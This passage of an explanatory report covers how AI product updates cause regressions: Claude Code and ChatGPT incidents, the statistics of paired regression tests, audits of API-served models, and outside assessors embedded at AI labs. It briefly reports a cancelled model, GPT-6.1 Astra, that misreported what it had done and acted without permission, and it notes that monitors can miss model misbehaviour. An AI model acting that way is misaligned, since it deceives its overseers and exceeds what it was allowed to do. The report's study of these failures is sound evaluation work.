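|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March – 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Caching bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March – 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
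| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 – 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Only the length limit was meant to offset a new model's style. Anthropic lowered the effort setting to trade some quality for speed, after users found that Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed to freeze. Anthropic had also meant to clear old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after an idle hour, but the caching bug kept clearing it at every turn, so Claude lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. The length limit lasted four days and can't have caused any complaint from before 16 April, so the other two changes probably account for most of what users noticed.

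The three changes were harder to find because they overlapped. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its employees' use of the tool reproduced the problems.

Anthropic has since said it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and keep measuring the effect of individual lines. It also plans to apply instructions written for one model only to that model. If a change might reduce intelligence, Anthropic plans to wait before releasing it and then roll it out gradually. More employees will also use the same version of Claude Code as the public.

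### Similar complaints, unchanged models

Users had made similar complaints about Claude in August and September 2025, but that time no retraining was involved. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report on the company's status page, describes two bugs. One degraded a small share of Claude Sonnet 4's responses from 5 August to 4 September and got worse from 29 August. The other affected some requests to Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Opus 3.

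Opus 4.1 also got worse for 56.5 hours in late August, after Anthropic rolled out new software for running its models. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison (2025) quotes the company's notice of "lower intelligence, malformed responses or issues with tool calling". Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, adds that complaints of declining quality often turn out to be unfounded.

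In its full postmortem, Anthropic identified three bugs and attributed Claude's problems to "infrastructure bugs alone", according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary. The bugs affected about 30% of Claude Code users. In the worst hour, they affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, so the same model can fail in more ways.

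Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, but detailed reports from users helped the company isolate the bugs. Its fixes included rolling back software changes and switching from an approximate to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens during sampling.

Users could hardly have distinguished these faults from those of a badly tuned model. The fixes are a better guide to the cause. OpenAI fixed ChatGPT by restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, while Anthropic fixed Claude by repairing the software around models it hadn't changed.

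### Names and a cancelled release

In September 2026, some ChatGPT users complained that nearly every response began with their name. OpenAI reduced how often this happened, but after GPT-6.2 came out in late November, users reported the opposite problem. In six conversations with one user, ChatGPT never used their name, even though it had access to it. On 8 December, Keverenge (2026) reported in *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* that a fix was coming. OpenAI's Justin Bleuel said the company had asked "the previous model" to use names less often and had overcorrected.

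Bleuel's wording suggests that an adjustment for one model remained in place for the next. Suppose the old model would use a name in 90% of responses without any instruction, and an instruction divides the odds by 20. This lowers the rate to a reasonable 31%. If the new model would use a name in only 20% of responses, the same adjustment lowers its rate to about 1%.

Other explanations are possible, because Bleuel didn't say whether OpenAI made the adjustment in a prompt or in training. ChatGPT told some users that it had instructions to avoid using names unless they asked, but a model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence.

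OpenAI caught another regression before it reached users. The company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Citing a Wall Street Journal report, Pearl (2026) writes in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model was less lazy than before, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done and would press on without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within the scope of a task and persisting when it gets difficult. The model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which this time detected the problem before release. The decision is consistent with OpenAI's 2025 promise to let deception block a launch.

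### How well the cases fit, and who decides what to publish

None of these incidents is a pure example of alignment training improving a model while an untouched component fails, though the names case could be the closest. If OpenAI did leave an old adjustment in place, the failure was like the advertising example from Sculley and colleagues, in which a second model keeps correcting an error that the first no longer makes.

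The goblin case fits the distillation problem well, because a later model learned from outputs that a style reward had distorted. But the goblins' spread from the Nerdy prompt to others happened within a single model and didn't involve a dependent component. Claude Code's system prompt was a dependent component, and a new model's wordy style made it unsuitable. However, the harm came from Anthropic's attempt to adapt the prompt to that model, and the company doesn't attribute the wordiness to alignment training.

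With GPT-4o, preference tuning made the model itself worse. The balance among the rewards, which is inside the training process, stopped working. The GPT-6.1 Astra case involved a trade-off between two behaviours of one model, and the 2025 Claude faults don't fit the mechanism at all.

Companies also choose which failures to describe, when and in how much detail. OpenAI didn't announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Anthropic published its account of the Claude Code problems roughly seven weeks after the first of them, as Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, pointed out to LeadDev. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of OpenAI's decision to cancel the model but argues that a private company shouldn't make that decision.

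Most of the published cases are failures that users could see. If safety training made a draft model less accurate, users would get the same answers a little more slowly, and the company would have little reason to write about it. The lack of public reports about draft models is therefore poor evidence that such failures are rare.

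## Which tests catch these regressions, and which miss them?

A test can catch a regression only if it runs the part that fails and measures what got worse. OpenAI's launch tests missed GPT-4o's flattery because none of them measured it, and Anthropic's first evaluations of the Claude Code length limit were too narrow to show the loss it caused. Even a test that does both may have too few questions to distinguish a small loss from chance.

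### Testing the model and testing the service

A benchmark suite tests the new model on fixed sets of questions and compares its scores with the old model's. It can show, for example, that preference tuning has made the model worse at arithmetic. But if engineers run the model without the draft model, safety filter or scoring model it works with in the product, the suite can't detect faults in those components.

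A test of the full served system sends the same questions through the product, with its real system prompt, sampling settings and surrounding models. It can catch an unsuitable scorer or a relaxed acceptance rule. But if it records only the answers and not their speed, it will miss an outdated draft model.

A lower score also doesn't show whether the new model or an old component is responsible. Engineers can separate the two with three runs: the old model with the old component, the new model with the old component, and the new model with a refitted component. In the example with tokens A and B from the section on guided decoding, these runs score 85%, 62% and 75%. Refitting the scorer recovers 13 of the 23 lost points, so the mismatch caused those 13 and the change in the model caused the other 10.

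### Counting answers that turn from right to wrong

If an update corrects 7% of a model's answers and breaks another 5%, the model's score rises by 2 points and the broken answers are easy to overlook. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, calls these negative flips. Its negative flip rate is the share of all questions that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) instead counts negative flips as a share of the questions the old model got right. If the old model scored 80%, the rate in this example is 5% by the first definition and 6.25% by the second, so published rates aren't always comparable.

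*MUSCLE* (2024) measured negative flips, which are inputs where an updated language model does worse than the old one. The flip rate sometimes exceeded 60%, even within one model family. Updates that improved the overall score only slightly tended to cause more flips. Summarisation produced many because its score is continuous, so even a slightly worse summary counts as a flip. Training an adapter to keep the new model compatible with the old one reduced the flips and kept most of the improvement.

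*FlipGuard* (2024) applies the idea to preference tuning. It distinguishes these regressions from the "alignment tax", a general loss of knowledge and reasoning, because a flip concerns the same task before and after the update. It proposes a constraint during training to reduce flips.

Rounding can flip answers even when nobody has changed the model. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budathoki et al., 2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' accuracy moved by up to 9% after a system change that was lossless in theory. A team should therefore run the old model twice to learn how many flips to expect from noise.

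### How many questions does a small loss take?

Suppose a company wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 77%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (the test's power). An observed difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the observed difference to exceed that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.80 standard errors in total.

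If each version answers its own random sample of n questions, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two versions' variances, divided by n. Setting the difference equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

With p₁ = 0.80 and p₂ = 0.77, each version needs about 2,940 questions. Using the old model's variance for both versions lowers this to about 2,800.

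A paired test gives both versions the same questions. Each question now contributes −1 if the answer got worse, +1 if it got better and 0 if its correctness stayed the same. If f is the share of answers that change correctness in either direction and δ the fall in accuracy, the variance per question is f − δ², which is almost f. The number of questions is then

$$N\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,f}{\delta^2}$$

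If 10% of answers change, the company needs about 870 questions. On average, 57 answers would go from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. Questions that both versions get right or both get wrong add nothing to the comparison.

| Answers that change correctness | Questions to detect a 3-point fall | Questions to detect a 1-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 440 | 3,900 |
| 10% | 870 | 7,800 |
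| 20% | 1,700 | 15,700 |
| Independent samples | 2,940 per version | 25,600 per version |

Tests often miss small losses because halving the size of a loss quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. With 500 questions and 10% of answers changing between right and wrong, a paired test would detect a real 3-point fall only a little over half the time, so a finding of "no significant regression" is weak evidence that nothing broke.

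Kotawala (2026) applied the paired formula to public leaderboards in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*. In 11 of 40 comparisons on one leaderboard, the benchmark had too few questions to resolve the displayed gap at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. Kotawala also warns against taking the sample size that several popular calculators return for independent groups and multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the two models' answers. This gives about half the correct number of questions, 515 instead of 1,028 in Kotawala's example.

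The share of answers that change matters as much as the number of questions when judging whether a score difference is real. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) reports that its 3.0-point gain was better evidence than its 3.5-point gain on the same number of questions, because fewer answers had changed. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) generally recommends pairing, which means comparing models question by question, because it reduces noise and requires no extra resources.

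Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version of the paired test, which looks only for losses. It counts how many of the changed answers got worse and compares that number with what fair coin tosses would produce. In the 3-point example, this reduces the number of questions needed from 870 to about 690. They applied the test to Llama 3.1 8B after storing some of the model's internal values less precisely. Accuracy fell by only 0.79% across several benchmarks, but the probability of so lopsided a result by chance was about 0.00002. In other cases, the test detected losses of 0.3%.

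They also recommend dropping questions whose answers are unlikely to flip, and cut MMLU-Pro, a large benchmark, by almost half while keeping most of the questions whose answers did. That works for small numerical changes, which mostly affect answers the model was nearly undecided about. It may work less well after retraining, judging by the title of *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*.

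When a model samples its answers at random, several answers per question give a steadier estimate. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), going from one answer per question to ten reduced the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. More answers can't replace more questions, though, because the remaining uncertainty comes from which questions are in the test.

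Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 64%. Dividing the 5% threshold by 20 brings that chance below 5%, but raises the number of questions each test needs in the paired example from 870 to about 1,660. Related questions also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. When Kotawala allowed for subject areas in MMLU-Pro, the number of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten that could not be distinguished from noise rose from four to six.

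Even a large paired test measures only the net change. If safety training makes a model refuse 20 harmful requests it used to answer, and answer 20 others it used to refuse, the test shows no difference. To find the safety regressions, somebody has to read the negative flips, which are the cases the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong.

### Checking a served model from outside

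Customers who use a model through an API (an interface for other programs) usually can't see what is running behind it. Researchers have developed statistical tests to check whether the served model matches the one its provider names.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) requires a trusted local copy of the model. For each prompt, the tester collects one response from the API and many from the local copy, scores them all and ranks the API's response among them. With 99 local responses, every rank from 1 to 100 is equally likely if the models are the same, so clustering at some ranks across prompts indicates a difference. The prompts resemble ordinary traffic, so a dishonest provider can't easily recognise the test and send it to the genuine model.

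*API-TAIL* (2026) calculates how likely the API's responses are under the named model, estimates the temperature from the same batch, and counts how many responses are suspiciously improbable. It doesn't need to generate responses locally. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compares the token probabilities that some APIs return, and can detect a single step of fine-tuning. However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities.

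This sensitivity helps the tests find unannounced changes, but it makes them a poor guide to regressions. A company that has just retrained its model already knows that the outputs differ, and a difference doesn't mean that the model is worse at its tasks. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), which tests the served system instead of the weights alone, acknowledges that text can't show which component changed or whether the change was deliberate. The tests would also miss a draft model that no longer matches the retrained model if the system checks its guesses exactly, because the check keeps the output distribution the same.

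### Moonshot's checks on other hosts

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, publishes model weights that other companies can host. It traced many complaints about odd benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings, then found widespread differences between its own API and other hosts' APIs. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the six checks in the company's Kimi Vendor Verifier.

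| Check | What it is meant to expose |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | A host that doesn't enforce the required settings, such as temperature |
| OCRBench | Basic faults in handling images, in about five minutes |
| MMMU Pro | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME2025 | Memory bugs and lost precision that appear only in long answers |
| K2VV ToolCall | Missing, unnecessary or badly formatted tool calls |
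| SWE-Bench | Failures in complete coding tasks |

The whole set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot hasn't released the SWE-Bench check because it needs a special environment to run.

An earlier version focused on tool calls. It replays a fixed set of conversations on the host's service and compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot's API, as EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes using it to debug Kimi K2 on vLLM, which led to the advice to use versions of the model with updated chat templates. This is evidence that a full-system check can find a fault outside the weights, although alignment training hadn't caused this one.

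The checks compare a host's answers with Moonshot's, so they could miss a mismatch that both share. They also don't measure speed. If a host switched to a new Kimi model but kept the old draft model, it could pass all six checks and still run more slowly.

### Removing one change at a time

When an update contains several changes, engineers can test each one by adding it alone to the old system or by removing it alone from the new one, and the two tests may give different results. In the invented flattery example from the previous section, adding any one change to the old model had almost no effect. Removing any one from the update would lower the share of flattering answers from 88% to 12%, so engineers would see at once that the combination was the problem.

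Anthropic removed lines from Claude Code's system prompt and found that the length limit was causing damage. This method can miss a fault when two changes each cause the same damage, because removing one leaves the other in place. Testing every combination would catch such faults, but ten changes have 1,024 combinations. The method also needs a test that measures the damage, and OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy.

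### Staged release and live monitoring

In a staged release, a company gives the new version to a small share of users first. Random assignment makes the comparison fair because both versions receive the same kind of traffic at the same time. The samples can also be far larger than any benchmark. If users give a thumbs-down to 1% of responses, detecting a rise to 1.1% takes about 163,000 responses per version, which a large chat service could collect quickly.

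A large sample doesn't help if the company measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI did in its A/B test of GPT-4o. Rare failures are also hard to see at this stage. A fault that affects one request in 100,000 would appear about ten times in a million requests, and the company would notice it only if someone knew what to search for.

Live monitoring after release can track speed, acceptance rate, answer length, refusals and complaints, and it helped OpenAI recognise the GPT-4o problem. But comparing this week with last week does not separate changes in the model from changes in what people ask, and changes in what people ask can lower acceptance, as they did for matoujin. Replaying a sample of recent requests on both versions, with users' permission, would make the comparison a paired test.

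### A check for each component

General tests don't reliably catch regressions in most of the components covered in the earlier sections, so each component needs its own check. Some of these checks have already found faults in published experiments, while others are so far only sensible advice.

| Component | Check | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Draft model | Acceptance length on fixed prompts | Exposed poor matches with specialised models |
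| Reward model | Accuracy on fresh responses from the new policy | Comparison with true success exposed a failure in one agent-training run |
| Reference model | Margins on the new preference data | Found many negative margins, but nobody has shown that the check predicts a failed second round |
| Empty-prompt estimate | Image quality without a prompt, then a swap with the old estimate | Swaps exposed damage from task fine-tuning |
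| Repeated sampling | Success within N samples | Exposed narrowing after training on maths |
| Distilled student | Safety scores before and after distillation | Exposed lost refusals, but refusal tests missed a change in attitude to risk |

Acceptance length is the easiest to measure because the serving software already counts accepted tokens. If each acceptance were independent, 10,000 drafted tokens would be enough to measure a 70% acceptance rate to within about 1 percentage point. But tokens in the same reply are related, so the sample should contain many different prompts, including some that the new model refuses. Engineers should also record the number of drafted tokens and the temperature, because both affect the result. The same measurement can reveal software faults, as when bedeks's correction to vLLM doubled the acceptance rate.

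To test a reward model, the developer samples pairs of responses from the tuned policy, asks people which they prefer and counts how often the reward model agrees. Detecting a fall in agreement from 75% to 70% takes about 1,250 new human comparisons for each policy, using the formula for independent samples. Matching results by prompt helps less here because the two policies write different responses.

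*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that accuracy on pairs may not predict how well a reward model selects the best of many answers, and that many reward models cope poorly with unfamiliar subjects, difficulty levels and formats. A company that uses best-of-16 should therefore have people judge the answer that the reward model picks from 16. For guided decoding, the equivalent test is to run the new policy with the old scorer, with a refitted scorer and with no scorer.

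Because answer length distorts reference margins, the developer should compare pairs of similar length before concluding that the reference is out of date.

For image models, the obvious check is to generate pictures with an empty prompt before and after tuning. Worse unprompted pictures don't always mean a regression, because they can accompany better prompted ones, as in *Diffusion-NPO*. Swapping the original model's empty-prompt estimate back in tests the effect on prompted pictures, which are what users see. Trying several guidance settings shows whether the old default still suits the tuned model.

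To measure success within k samples, a developer can draw n answers per question, where n is larger than k, and count the correct ones, c. The estimate is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@k is estimated as the share of all possible groups of k sampled answers that contain at least one correct answer. With 2 correct answers out of 20, the estimate for k = 5 is 45%. The developer should set k to the number of samples that the product uses.

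For a distilled student, the developer should run the safety tests in every prompt format that customers can use, and add dilemmas like those in Tang and Yen's experiments to the usual refusal tests. Kadadekar's TAIS screen is a similar check for speculative decoding. So far, it has confirmed that a setup was safe but has not caught a faulty one.

### What companies have to disclose

System cards are documents in which AI companies describe a new model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, with safeguards adapted to each model's capabilities. OpenAI's announcement of the GPT-5.6 preview lists checks that run while the model is writing, and describes testing the safeguards against realistic attacks. The exact configuration varies between models. So OpenAI does test part of the served system, but it does this to protect against misuse. The announcement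 does not specify whether its other evaluations used the same draft models and sampling settings as the public service.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI has a safety chapter for the most capable models. It calls for evaluations in conditions that match a model's expected use, for example with equivalent tools, which supports testing more than the weights alone. But the chapter concerns large-scale risks to society, so a slower service or a less varied image generator would fall outside it.

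### What outside assessors can see

Outside evaluators have mostly worked through APIs. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, received API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards, along with a guide to setting up Codex. Tests like these run some of the serving software, but the evaluator can't replace a component to find out what it contributes.

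Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final model shortly before release isn't enough, partly because many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it offers such evaluations, but the argument fits the failures in the earlier sections well.

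In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a way to close the gap between what evaluators know about the company's systems and what the company knows. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in certain categories, including model architecture, which might cover a draft model built into the target network. The announcement commits METR to risk assessments but doesn't list serving components as a subject.

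METR's first published assessment under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), instead examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* gives their subjects as alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

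| Assessor | Published scope at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs by analysing models' internal states |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a preliminary plan to test its monitors |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations |

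The access OpenAI gives is narrower than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project with a handful of models and selected evaluations, and says the terms are "not comparable" to employee-like access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

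None of these stated subjects is a draft model, a guidance setting or a distilled student. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI offers assessors source code and model checkpoints where an evaluation needs them, so they might be able to examine such parts. Monitors are the closest match. A monitor set up to recognise one model's misbehaviour may miss the same behaviour after further training changes how the model reasons or writes. Apollo Research and METR both plan to look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitoring would miss.
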